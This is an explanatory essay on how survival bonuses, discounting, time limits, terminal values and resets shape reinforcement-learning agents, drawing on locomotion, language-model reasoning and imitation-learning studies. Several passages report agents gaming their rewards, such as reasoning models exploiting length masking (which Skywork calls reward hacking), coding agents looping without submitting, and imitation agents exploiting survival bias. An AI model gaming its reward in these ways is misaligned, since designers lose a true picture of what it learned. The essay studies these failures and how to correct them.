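Simulated walking tasks often use the opposite of a step penalty, a fixed reward for every step on which the figure hasn't fallen. Since a fall usually ends the episode, this survival bonus rewards longer episodes. The rest of the reward is mainly for moving forward, with deductions for effort and awkward joint positions.

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained the two-legged figure Walker2D with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5. They averaged ten runs for each value and left the bonus out of the test scores, so a larger bonus couldn't raise a score directly. The default value of 1 clearly did best. With no bonus, the figure tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced without taking a step.

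Standing still isn't the best policy just because the bonus is large. A figure that walks without falling collects the same bonus and the reward for moving as well. The bonus discourages walking only if walking risks a fall. Suppose that walking adds v to the reward per step and has a probability h of ending in a fall at each step, while standing is perfectly safe. Ignoring any time limit, walking is then better when

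v > bγh/(1 − γ)

where b is the bonus. At their γ of 0.99, a 1 percent risk of falling means that v has to be about 1 for a bonus of 1 and about 5 for a bonus of 5. A skilled walker has a tiny h and should walk under either bonus. A beginner falls often, so a large bonus favours standing before the agent has learned to walk safely.

This agrees with the paper's description of standing as a local minimum: small changes make it worse, although a much better behaviour exists. It is evidence about what training finds, but it doesn't show that standing was optimal. Reda and colleagues met the same problem when the agent controlled target joint angles instead of forces, because one fixed set of angles was enough to stand and collect the bonus. They avoided it by starting training from a wider range of poses.

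### Discounting as another way to charge for time

When the agent earns nothing until it finishes, discounting can shorten episodes without a step penalty. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) applies discounting to language models that write out their reasoning before answering a mathematics question. Each token, a word or piece of a word, is a step. The episode ends when the model finishes its answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

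Researchers multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each reasoning token, so a correct answer earned more if the reasoning was shorter. They did not discount a separate reward for correct formatting. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage point on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, because models sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

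The experiments used four models and compared training with and without discounting. Accuracy is the percentage of questions answered correctly on the first attempt, and length is the average number of tokens in a response.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Length, undiscounted | Length, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
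| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.46 | 29.85 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00 | 59.50 | 737 | 582 |
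| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00 | 10.67 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.21 | 27.43 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.13 | 34.76 | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13 to 43 percent shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than about 1.2 points. The evidence for shorter responses is good, since every model's responses were shorter on every test. The evidence for the apparent gains in accuracy is much weaker. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so Phi-4's improvement there amounts to fewer than two questions. The discounted models could also receive more attempts per question during training, to make up for their shorter responses.

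The accuracies agree partly because the researchers chose γ from the settings that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, picking the one with the shortest responses. When they varied γ on another model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values reliably shortened the responses but could reduce accuracy. This is consistent with their proof that a γ close enough to 1 puts accuracy first and length second. They also limited how much each update could change the model, because otherwise it could learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

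Ayoub and colleagues describe a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting in this setting. Both favour the shorter of two equally accurate ways of answering, provided the penalty is small enough. But discounting reduces only the reward for correct answers, since a wrong answer is worth zero at any length, while a penalty subtracts reward for every token, whether the answer is right or wrong.

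Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a hard problem with 500 tokens of reasoning. With γ = 0.9999, the attempt is worth about 0.0095, while giving up is worth zero. With no discounting and a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the attempt is worth 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, so the model does better by giving a wrong answer at once, which ends the episode and stops the penalties.

Whether giving up is a fault depends on what the designer wants. A step penalty gives the model a reason to stop working on a problem it can't solve, while discounting doesn't. If the designer would rather have a long attempt with a small chance of success, discounting is the safer choice.

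These experiments don't show that discounting would stop a loop like the one in the running example, because the models get no reward for extra reasoning and so have no loop reward to give up.

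## What a time limit does to the comparison

A time limit can stop an agent from circling even when the loop gives reward. If every episode stops after T steps, an agent circling for r reward per step can't collect more than rT. Whether this makes the agent finish the task depends on how its learning algorithm handles the time after the cut-off, and on whether the agent can see how much time is left.

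With γ = 0.995 and no time limit, the loop in the running example is worth 200 and the walk is worth 95.1, so the optimal agent circles. A 50-step limit leaves plenty of time for the 11-step walk, but it can lead to three different behaviours.

| How the algorithm treats the cut-off | Value of looping | Value of leaving at once | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a real ending, with the clock hidden | 44.3 | 95.1 | walks to the goal |
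| As an interruption, with more reward to come | 200 | 95.1 | loops |
| As a real ending, with the clock visible | 44.3 | 95.1 | loops for 39 steps, then walks, for 113.7 |

Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe a widely used software library that connects environments to learning algorithms. They distinguish two ways for an episode to stop. An episode terminates when the agent reaches a certain state, which usually means that it has succeeded or failed. An episode is truncated when time runs out, though it could have continued. The library's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, didn't clearly separate the two.

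### What the agent learns from the last step

Many algorithms learn from an episode before it ends. They keep an estimate V(s) of the return from each state s. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, they move V(s) towards a target, normally r + γV(s′). This is called bootstrapping, because the algorithm uses its own estimate in place of the rewards it hasn't seen yet. No rewards follow a terminal state, so the target for a step into one is just r.

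Suppose the agent is still in A when the 50th step ends. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the possible targets:

- If the cut-off counts as a real ending, the target is r.
- If the cut-off is a truncation, the target is r + γV(s′), as after any other step. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping.
- If the agent sees the clock, it keeps a separate estimate V(s, k) for each number k of remaining steps. The target is r + γV(s′, k − 1), or just r when the last step has gone. They call this time-awareness.

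The environment and its rewards are the same in all three cases, and so is γ.

### A cut-off that counts as the end

If nothing follows the cut-off, a loop that pays 1 per step is worth

(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

from the start of the episode. For γ = 0.995 and T = 50 this is 44.3, less than half the value of walking to the goal. The limit can therefore do what no choice of γ could do for a distant goal. With the goal 38 steps away, finishing is still worth 83.1, and the loop is still worth only 44.3.

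The shorter of the formula's two horizons, T and 1/(1 − γ), mostly determines the loop's value. The loop is worth nearly T when T is much shorter, because discounting has little time to take effect, and nearly 1/(1 − γ) when T is much longer. At γ = 0.995, the discounting horizon is 200 steps, so a limit of 50 has a large effect, while a limit of 1,000 only lowers the loop's value from 200 to 198.7.

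The agent needs at least 11 steps to reach the goal, so the time limit can't be shorter than that. The longest limit that still makes finishing the better choice depends on γ. The loop earns more than the goal once the limit reaches 234 steps for γ = 0.99, 129 steps for γ = 0.995 and 105 steps for γ = 0.999. Without discounting, this happens at 101 steps, when the loop's total reward first exceeds 100. For γ between the thresholds of 0.715 and 0.989, finishing is better however long the limit is.

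These figures compare two plans from the first step of an episode. An agent that can't see the clock also has to learn from later steps, when A looks exactly the same but less time remains. If it always stays, one update in 50 has a target of 1 and the other 49 have a target of 1 + γV(A). A one-step learner then settles at

V(A) = 1/(1 − 0.995 × 49/50) = 40.2

This is the formula for a loop that can end by accident, at a rate of 1 in 50, and the agent can't tell a time limit from a random ending.

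But this hazard depends on the agent's own behaviour. Pardo and colleagues note that if an agent stays in its starting state for the whole episode, the episode has a 1/T chance of ending there on each step, while if it always moves away, that chance is zero. In the running example, this can make learning unstable. An agent that always stays learns that the loop is worth about 40, so leaving looks better. Once it leaves promptly, the cut-off never happens in A, and one extra step there is worth 1 + 0.995 × 95.1 = 95.6, slightly more than the 95.1 for leaving at once, so the agent has a reason to start staying again.

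If the agent can act at random, it can compromise by leaving A with a probability of about 10 percent at each step. This has an expected return of about 98.5, higher than leaving at once. Without a time limit, no such mixture could beat the better of the two fixed plans, leaving at once or never leaving. With a limit, early laps carry little risk, but late ones can leave the agent too little time to reach the goal.

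### A cut-off that interrupts

Under partial-episode bootstrapping, the 50th step in the loop has the same target as every other step. The estimate satisfies V(A) = 1 + γV(A), as it does without a limit, so it rises to 200 and the agent loops. The limit affects which experience the agent collects but not its objective.

Bootstrapping at the time limit is right when the limit exists only for the designer's convenience. Frequent resets show the agent a wider variety of situations, but the agent shouldn't act as if no reward were possible after step 50. When the task is to keep a pole upright, bootstrapping teaches the agent to value balancing beyond the end of the training episode. In CoastRunners, however, it removes the protection that the limit would have given against looping in the lagoon.

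The usual way of reporting results can hide this. The looping agent has learned the optimal policy for a task without a time limit but was tested on a task with one. It scores 50 points per episode, while an agent that walks to the goal scores 100, so the looping agent appears to have learned badly. If the test lasted 200 steps, the same agent would score 200 and appear to have done twice as well as the one that finished.

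Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference between termination and truncation with a race of a fixed number of laps, which the agent should complete as quickly as possible. If the episode terminates after the last lap, the agent can cross the line on a path that would lead to a crash, because the crash would come after the episode ends. If the episode is truncated there instead, the agent should drive as if the race were continuing, which is safer but earns less reward within the laps that count.

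### An agent that sees the clock

To find the best plan for an agent with a visible clock, one can work backwards from the end of the episode. With ten or fewer steps left, the goal is out of reach, so the agent should stay and collect 1 per step. With exactly 11 steps left, leaving is worth 95.1 and staying 10.7, so it should leave. With 12 left, it can stay for one step and then leave, which is worth 95.6. The same calculation applies at 13 steps, 14 steps and so on up to 50, where the total is

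(1 − γ³⁹)/(1 − γ) + γ³⁹ × 95.1 = 113.7

The agent therefore loops for 39 steps and then walks to the goal, reaching it on the last step allowed. Without a time limit, it would postpone the goal forever.

The agent delays until the last moment only if γ is above 0.989, the same threshold at which an agent without a time limit switches from finishing to looping. At γ = 0.98, a step of delay reduces the total discounted reward, so the agent leaves at once and the time limit has no effect. The agent reaches the goal in both cases, so a designer who tests only for that would miss the delay.

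Pardo and colleagues illustrate last-minute behaviour with a two-state problem they call the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and it receives a reward of -1 on every later step there. The best plan is to stay in A until one step remains and then jump, so that the episode ends before any penalty. An agent that can observe the time remaining can learn this plan. They say the best feasible policy for an agent that can't is never to jump.

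Leaving at the last possible moment is only optimal if nothing can go wrong on the way. If each step of the 11-step walk had a 5 percent chance of making no progress, an agent that left with 11 steps remaining would arrive only 57 percent of the time, so it should leave some steps earlier. Another problem in the same paper has this kind of uncertainty. A car is stuck in a slow queue, nine places from an exit, and reaching the exit gives the only reward. Waiting moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80 percent of the time but has a 10 percent risk of a crash that ends the episode. An agent that could observe the time left learned to adjust its risks to that time and its position. Agents that couldn't observe it learned worse mixtures of waiting and overtaking, which varied with the random seed used for the run.

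### The three treatments in experiments

Pardo and colleagues compared all three treatments in a small grid with two goals. One corner gives a reward of 50 and the opposite corner gives 20. Each move gives −1, staying put gives 0, and an episode ends at a goal or after three steps. The agent starts in a random cell and learns by Q-learning with γ = 0.99.

- The agent that treated the limit as a real ending, without seeing the clock, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it didn't have time to get there.
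- The agent with a clock went for the nearest goal when it had time and otherwise stayed put.
- The agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off always went for the goal worth 50, since it learned as if it had unlimited time.

The first of these policies looks odd, because an agent trained only on three-step episodes should have learned to ignore goals it can't reach in time. The mistake comes from averaging. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. For cells further away, about two thirds of the updates include the next cell's estimated value, and the rest don't because time has run out. Substituting into the paper's formula gives values of about 31.3 for a cell two steps from the goal, 19.7 at three steps and 12.0 at four. An agent that starts four steps away can't reach the goal before the episode ends, and trying gives it a total reward of -3. That cell has a positive value only because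 episodes that started closer to the goal had already raised the estimates along the route.

The same paper used Hopper, a simulated one-legged figure that earns reward for moving forward and for not falling. With a 300-step limit and a visible clock, the figure learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which the paper calls a "photo finish". It would have fallen if the simulation had continued. Like the last-minute departure in the running example, this is a change in behavior that makes sense only because the episode is about to end.

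Without a clock and with γ = 1, the figure stayed in place and collected at least the bonus for staying alive. Like the Walker2D figure's standing still under a large bonus, this loop was probably a training failure, not the optimal policy. Pardo and colleagues found training without a clock highly unstable at γ = 1, because the conflicting targets differ most when the missing future rewards are not discounted.

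When the algorithm bootstrapped at the cut-off, the figure could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, after training on episodes of only 200 steps. The agent could learn to keep going because it learned from each short episode how good its final position was, and a position just before a fall is poor.

A task without any terminal states gave a similar result. The agent controlled a ball and earned 1 each time it pushed a cube to a target, which then moved somewhere else. The designer wanted the agent to repeat this loop. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped at each cut-off reached many more targets than the one that treated the cut-off as the end of the task.

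Reda and colleagues confirmed the benefit with a different algorithm, TD3, and a limit of 1,000 steps. The largest improvements were for two simulated figures that often reached the limit. The limit can still affect learning at their γ of 0.99, even though it is ten times as long as the discounting horizon. A one-step learner that sees an ending once every 1,000 steps values a steady reward of 1 at 91.0 instead of 100. The rule that the shorter horizon governs is therefore reliable for the return from the start of an episode, but less so for what an agent learns when it can't observe the time.

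### Language models that run out of room

Language model training also needs limits, because a model may write for a very long time before it answers. A limit on tokens or turns can cut the model off before it finishes its response or submits its work, so the designer has to decide what reward an unfinished response gets.

One common choice is to score a response that the limit cuts off as a failure. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for mathematical reasoning, gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and by default it punished any cut-off response. This favours short responses, but it also penalises sound reasoning that needed more tokens. The system eventually adopted a gradual penalty, which is 0 for the first 16,384 tokens and rises linearly to 1 over the next 4,096. A correct answer that uses every token therefore scores 0, still better than the −1 for a short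 wrong answer.

The effect of such a penalty depends on the score for failure. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) adapted the penalty for agents that fix software bugs in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. Their penalty rises with the number of steps beyond a threshold, again to a maximum of 1, but a failed fix scores 0 instead of −1. An agent that solves the problem on the last permitted step therefore scores the same as one that gives up early. Halfway through the penalty range, continuing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50 percent, compared with 25 percent under DAPO's scores.

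Researchers can also leave unfinished responses out of the update, which they call masking or overlong filtering. The model then learns nothing from them. In DAPO's experiments, adding this filter to a basic algorithm raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36 percent. Adding the gradual penalty later raised it from 38 to 41. Each figure is an average over 32 attempts per question, but the test is small, so I'd put more weight on the first gain than the second.

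Masking responses that reach the length limit lets a model avoid the penalty for failing. These algorithms compare several responses to the same question, then make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. A wrong answer counts against the model but a masked response has no effect, so on a question it can't solve, the model is penalized less for running out of tokens than for answering. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found a pattern consistent with this. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, masking improved accuracy among finished responses, but the share of unfinished responses rose steadily and overall accuracy fell. The report calls this "a form of reward hacking", though it also suggests that the shrinking amount of usable data may have limited the model's improvement.

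Skywork scored unfinished responses as 0. About 40 percent of responses hit the length limit at first, and the model initially raised its reward mainly by finishing more often. Accuracy among finished responses fell sharply, then recovered later. After this stage of training, a model that had averaged about 12,500 tokens per response used about 5,400, with comparable accuracy when it was allowed 32,000.

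*Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, reports a result that is compatible with Skywork's, though it seems to be the opposite. The share of over-long responses that were repetitive and failed to stop grew without masking, but fell and stayed low with it. Skywork measured the share of all responses that hit the limit, while *Part I* measured the share of cut-off responses that were repetitive. Masking could make cut-offs more common while making a smaller share of them repetitive. At a limit of 20,000 tokens, the masked models in *Part I* did tend to write longer responses.

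The length of the limit probably explains some of the disagreement as well. *Part I* found masking clearly useful at 8,000 tokens and much less so at 20,000, where most of the responses it removed were repetitive or didn't end. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that masking helped stabilise training, but that a final stage with a 32,000-token limit went better without it. A short limit interrupts a lot of good reasoning, so scoring every cut-off as a failure penalises that reasoning too. Most responses that reach a long limit were never going to finish, and a designer wants to discourage those.

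A cut-off can leave a looping agent with no reward. *SWE-Master* (2026) trains coding agents to resolve reported software problems. In about 20 percent of early training runs, the agents kept writing tests, changing the code and testing again until they hit a limit without submitting their work. These runs received no reward, but when the researchers checked the unsubmitted code, about 24 percent of them had already solved the problem.

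Those agents circled even though the rewards favoured submitting. Submitting a correct fix scored 1 and circling scored 0, so an agent with any chance of being right did better by submitting. *SWE-Master* attributes the circling to a lack of confidence and to overly strict tests the agents had written themselves. Training then made the problem worse because good work that went unsubmitted scored 0, and average reward fell until training collapsed.

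The remedy was to submit the agent's work automatically at the cut-off and give half the usual reward if it was correct. In theory, this weakens the incentive to stop, since running out of time with a correct fix now scores 0.5 instead of 0. It helps because the agent learns which of its unfinished attempts were correct. An agent that is more than 50 percent sure of its fix still does better by submitting it than by testing until time runs out. *SWE-MILE* (2026) reduces the reward the longer the agent continues after its work first passes the checks. An agent whose work passes on turn 20 but who continues to a limit of 100 turns scores 0.2.

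*SWE-Master* also gives its agents a visible clock by reporting the number of remaining steps after every turn. In the running example, a clock lets the agent loop until the last moment. The agents in *SWE-Master* earn nothing for extra testing, so they gain no reward by delaying, and the clock only helps them submit in time.

*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) also bootstraps at a cut-off. It pauses each response after about 8,000 tokens, updates the model, and lets unfinished responses continue in the next round, up to about 24,000 tokens. For the update, it assumes that the next state is worth the same as the last one the model reached, so a pause doesn't count as a failure. Because the value estimates come only from finished responses, and only a correct final answer earns a reward, a model can't raise its estimated return just by continuing to write, the way the looping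 agent does at γ = 0.995 by continuing to loop.

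## How the ending of an episode changes what a loop is worth

Terminal states have a value of zero only by convention. Because of that convention, ending the episode lowers the agent's return if the rewards it would otherwise collect are mostly positive, and raises it if they are mostly negative. In the running example at γ = 0.995, reaching the goal means giving up a loop worth 200. With a step penalty of 2, the loop is worth −200, so the agent does better by ending the episode.

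A designer can change this by giving the terminal state a different value or by letting the task go on after the goal.

### Giving the terminal state a value

Suppose that being in the terminal state is worth V instead of zero. The agent gets there after d steps, so V counts for γ^d × V at the start of the walk:

F = γ^(d−1) × R + γ^d × V

One way to produce such a value is to give a reward of (1 − γ)V at every step forever in the terminal state, since the discounted sum of those rewards is V.

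In the running example at γ = 0.995, finishing becomes better than looping once V exceeds about 110.8. At γ = 0.7, the threshold is only 25.7 because the loop is worth so little at that discount factor. At γ = 0.98, the agent already finishes, and V would have to fall below −39.6 for it to prefer looping. Setting V to any of these values has the same effect as a step penalty of (1 − γ)V.

Yin and colleagues propose treating the terminal value as a setting to tune. They point out that if two paths end after different numbers of steps, some terminal value can reverse the order of their discounted returns, because V loses less to discounting on the shorter path. When every step pays the same reward c, the order reverses at V = c/(1 − γ). In CartPole, which pays 1 per step, that value is 100 at γ = 0.99. With any higher terminal value, the optimal agent would drop the pole as soon as it could.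 In Acrobot, which pays −1 per step, a terminal value below −100 would make the agent avoid finishing. (The paper's theorem omits this second reversal, apparently through a misprint, but it follows from the same algebra.)

A terminal value also fixes the three-state example, where the agent prefers a loop with a negative return to ending the episode. With a terminal value of V = 2/γ, ending the episode is worth −1 + γ from the first state, while circling is still worth −1, so the agent ends the episode.

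They generally advise lowering the terminal value when rewards are positive and raising it when rewards are negative. This is meant to recover the policy with the highest undiscounted total, which is not always the policy the designer wants. In the running example, circling has an infinite undiscounted total. A designer who chose V to recover that policy would lower it below −39.6 at γ = 0.98, and an agent that had been finishing the task would circle instead.

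### A goal that sends the agent back to the start

Now suppose that the goal pays 100 and returns the agent to state A, where it can loop or walk again. Finishing has become a loop too, with a lap of 11 steps and a payment at the end of each lap. Its return F satisfies F = γ^(d−1) × R + γ^d × F, which gives

F = γ^(d−1) × R/(1 − γ^d)

This is the terminal-value formula with V equal to the return from the start, since that is where the agent goes next.

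| γ | Loop for ever | Walk once, then the episode ends | Walk again and again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 81.7 | 410 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 95.1 | 1,773 |

The far-sighted agent, which looped when the goal ended the episode, now finishes by a wide margin. Multiplying both returns by (1 − γ^d)/r shows why. Finishing is better when

γ^(d−1) × R/r > 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(d−1)

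The right-hand side is what the agent would earn from a loop with a reward of 1 per step during one 11-step walk to the goal. An agent that walks to the goal gives up only those 11 steps of looping, whereas it gave up all future looping when the goal ended the episode.

Dividing both sides by γ^(d−1) leaves R/r on the left and 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(d−1) on the right. That sum falls steadily as γ rises and reaches d at γ = 1, so there is at most one threshold. For the running example it is about 0.713, almost the same as the old lower threshold of 0.715, and the upper threshold at 0.989 has disappeared. A short-sighted agent still loops because the first reward of 100 is as far away as before.

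With a reset and γ near 1, the choice depends on the average reward per step. The loop gives r = 1 and the repeated walk gives R/d = 100/11, or about 9.1. A reset can also make distant goals worth reaching. When a goal 38 steps away ended the episode, no discount factor made the walk worthwhile. With a reset, the walk averages about 2.6 per step and is better than the loop at any γ above about 0.955. The finishing reward needed to beat the loop is also much smaller. At γ = 0.999, it was about 1,010 when the goal ended the episode, but with a reset anything above about 11.1 is enough.

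If the reset takes k steps, each lap lasts 11 + k steps, and near γ = 1 the walk remains better as long as k is below 89. At γ = 0.995, the walk remains better even if the reset takes up to 117 steps. A terminal state is the extreme case, in which the reset never finishes.

Most training programs already put the agent back at the start after every episode, but this alone doesn't have the effect described here. The return must also carry over into the next episode, so that the target for the last step is R + γV(A) instead of R. The agent's movements may look identical either way. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone tested a goal that carries the return over, with human trainers supplying the rewards.

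### How large the bonus for a reset should be

Georgiev and colleagues study the same change for planning problems with costs. A robot has to reach a goal repeatedly, and after each arrival it returns to the start and receives a bonus. The robot minimises its average cost per step, without discounting. They ask when the lowest-cost route for a single trip is also the best one to repeat forever.

If a lap has total cost C, takes S steps including the reset and earns a bonus B, its average cost per step is (C − B)/S. If B is too small, the robot does better by staying in some low-cost cycle that never reaches the goal. Raising B too far may make it prefer a shorter route with a higher total cost, because a quicker lap brings the next bonus sooner.

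Suppose the robot's lowest-penalty route takes 10 steps and has a total penalty of 20, a shorter route takes 6 steps and has a total penalty of 26, and the robot can push against a wall for a penalty of 0.5 per step.

| Bonus | Average cost, cheapest route | Average cost, shorter route | Average cost, wall | Optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.5 | push against the wall |
| 25 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | cheapest route |
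| 50 | −3.0 | −4.0 | 0.5 | shorter route |

To beat a goal-free cycle that costs c per step, the bonus has to be at least C* − S*c, where C* and S* are the cost and length of the cheapest route. Here that is 20 − 10 × 0.5 = 15. To keep the robot off a shorter route with cost C and length S, the bonus can be at most

(S*C − SC*)/(S* − S)

which is (260 − 120)/4 = 35 here. Longer routes can add another lower limit, because they spread their cost over more steps and so have an advantage when the bonus is small. Proposition 4 of the paper states that the cheapest single-trip route is also the best one to repeat if and only if the bonus satisfies all these limits. The formula printed in the proposition for comparing routes has no units of cost, so it can't be a limit on a bonus. The limits given here come from the inequality in the paper's proof.

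If every step has a positive cost, a bonus of exactly C*, the cost of the cheapest route to the goal, always works. It brings that route's average cost to zero, while every other route still averages zero or more and every cycle that never reaches the goal averages more than zero. In the example, C* is 20, which lies between 15 and 35. But the designer has to know C* before the robot has found the best route.

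The shorter route is the right choice if the robot really will repeat the trip all day and the bonus reflects what each delivery is worth. It is a mistake only if the trip is repeated just for training and the designer cares about how well a single trip goes.

### A patrol robot that stops at its dock

A loop can also be the intended behaviour, as when a robot should patrol a building. The robot receives a reward of 1 for every step of its round. The designer also gives it a reward of 100 for reaching a charging dock 11 steps away, so that it learns where the dock is. Docking ends the episode.

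The numbers are the same as in the running example, but now the designer wants the agent to loop. The robot patrols at γ = 0.995 but abandons its patrol for the dock at γ = 0.98. Lowering γ from 0.995 to 0.98 would fix the boat's behavior in the lagoon, but it causes the patrol robot to fail.

The designer could instead make docking a pause, after which the robot walks 11 steps back and resumes its round. The result then depends on how often the robot receives a reward for docking.

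If the dock gives its reward only once and reaching it no longer ends the episode, visiting it and then patrolling for ever is worth 113.8 at γ = 0.98 and 274.2 at γ = 0.995. Both values are higher than for patrolling alone, so the robot spends 22 steps away from its round to visit the dock once, then returns to patrolling for good.

Removing the ending makes things worse if the dock pays 100 at every visit, because the robot can then earn an average of 100/22, or about 4.5, per step by walking back and forth between the patrol route and the dock. This beats patrolling at both discount factors, even though the robot at γ = 0.995 patrolled properly when docking ended the episode. To prevent this, the designer has to limit how often the dock pays. If it paid at most once in 1,000 steps, for example by paying only for charging an empty battery, the robot would spend 978 of every 1,000 steps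 on patrol.

A designer who has to keep the ending could give it a negative terminal value. At γ = 0.98, any value below −39.6 keeps a patrolling robot on its round. A robot that starts one step from the dock needs a value below about −60, because the reward of 100 is so close. Yin and colleagues give a formula for a terminal value that is guaranteed to work from every state when all rewards are positive. If the steps towards the dock gave a tiny positive reward, so that the formula applied, the result would be about −6,240. That value is safe, but it is about a hundred times larger in magnitude than necessary, and values of that size can make training less stable.

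### When a program learns the reward from demonstrations

A designer who writes the rewards at least knows whether they are positive or negative. In imitation learning, a program may produce the rewards, and their sign can depend on a detail of the formula unrelated to the task.

Adversarial imitation learning starts from recordings of an expert. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns more when its actions look like the expert's. Let D be the estimated probability that an action came from the expert. Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward:

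- −log(1 − D), which is never negative
- log D, which is never positive
- log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above one half and negative when it is below

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice of reward formula matters because these algorithms usually leave the value of terminal states at zero, often implicitly. The agent then gains by staying in the episode under the positive formula, which later papers call survival bias, and by ending the episode under the negative one, which they call termination bias.

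Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derive the discount factor above which looping beats finishing in an idealised case. A perfect discriminator gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the expert would do and 0 otherwise. One step from the goal, the agent can copy the expert, which earns 1 and ends the episode. It can also alternate between a wrong action and a right one, which earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, for a discounted return of γ/(1 − γ²). Alternating is better once γ exceeds about 0.618, however long the demonstration is. At γ = 0.99, alternating is worth 49.7, compared with 1 for finishing. There is no upper threshold here, because reaching the goal gives no more reward than any other correct step.

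The three-state example in Kostrikov and colleagues shows that training a real discriminator on the looping agent's behavior may not correct this. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The agent goes from the first state to the second, back to the first, to the second again and then to the goal.

The move from the first state to the second makes up half of both the expert's and the agent's moves, so a fully trained discriminator gives it a D of one half. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, so its D is two thirds. The move back has a D of zero. With the positive formula, the rewards are about 0.30, 0.48 and 0 (the paper uses base-10 logarithms, which doesn't affect the comparison). At γ = 0.99, the return is about 1.06 for the agent's detour and 0.77 for the expert's path. The detour lowers the return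 only if γ is below about 0.73.

#### Learning without any demonstrations

The bias can be strong enough to replace imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator at 0.5 for every action, so that the positive formula gave the same reward at every step. On Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations. It scored higher than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has learned from the expert.

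The same formula failed when the task was to finish quickly. In simulations where a robot arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another, agents with the positive reward completely failed to reproduce the behaviour in 600 human demonstrations.

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two small tests that separate the two biases. The agent can alternate between two states for up to 10 steps or move to a terminal state early. Every reward is 1 in the first test, so the agent should stay, and −1 in the second, so it should leave. They tried three implementations of the same imitation algorithm, GAIL, with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert when staying was right and did worse than random when leaving was right. The third did the reverse, so ranking the implementations by one test would give the wrong order for the other.

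These tests also exposed a problem in a program that learns rewards from comparisons between pairs of short clips. It compared clips of equal length and ignored the fact that some led to an early ending. Every clip in these tests earned the same reward, so the program could learn nothing from the comparisons, and the agent followed whatever reward the random starting values produced. Some runs reached expert level, while others did no better than chance.

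#### Learning what the ending is worth

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* corrects this by learning a reward for the terminal state as well. The program marks terminal states with an extra input and adds them to both the expert's recordings and the agent's, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert tends to end up there. If the learned reward is a, the terminal state is worth a/(1 − γ). This is the V in the earlier formula, estimated from demonstrations.

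With this change, the robot arm quickly learned both tasks from the human demonstrations. Agents without the correction failed completely, which is good evidence that the treatment of endings matters. The overall improvement over older algorithms is harder to attribute to one cause, because the new system also reused old experience to learn from fewer steps.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) provide stronger evidence in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*. They trained more than 500,000 agents with varied settings on ten tasks, five of which had episodes of varying length where lasting longer usually meant doing better. On those five, the positive formula did much better than the others when the terminal state had no learned reward, but this advantage disappeared when the terminal state had one. This suggests that much of the earlier success came from the survival bias,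 which happened to suit the tasks, rather than from imitation.

Researchers disagree about how to calculate the terminal value. Kostrikov and colleagues tried inserting a/(1 − γ) directly and found it much less stable than letting the agent learn the value step by step. *LS-IQ* (2023), which presents a related imitation method, uses the direct formula. The formula causes less trouble there, possibly because the method fixes terminal rewards at a maximum for the expert's data and a minimum for the agent's, so 1/(1 − γ) doesn't multiply a changing estimate.

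#### Endings that differ from each other

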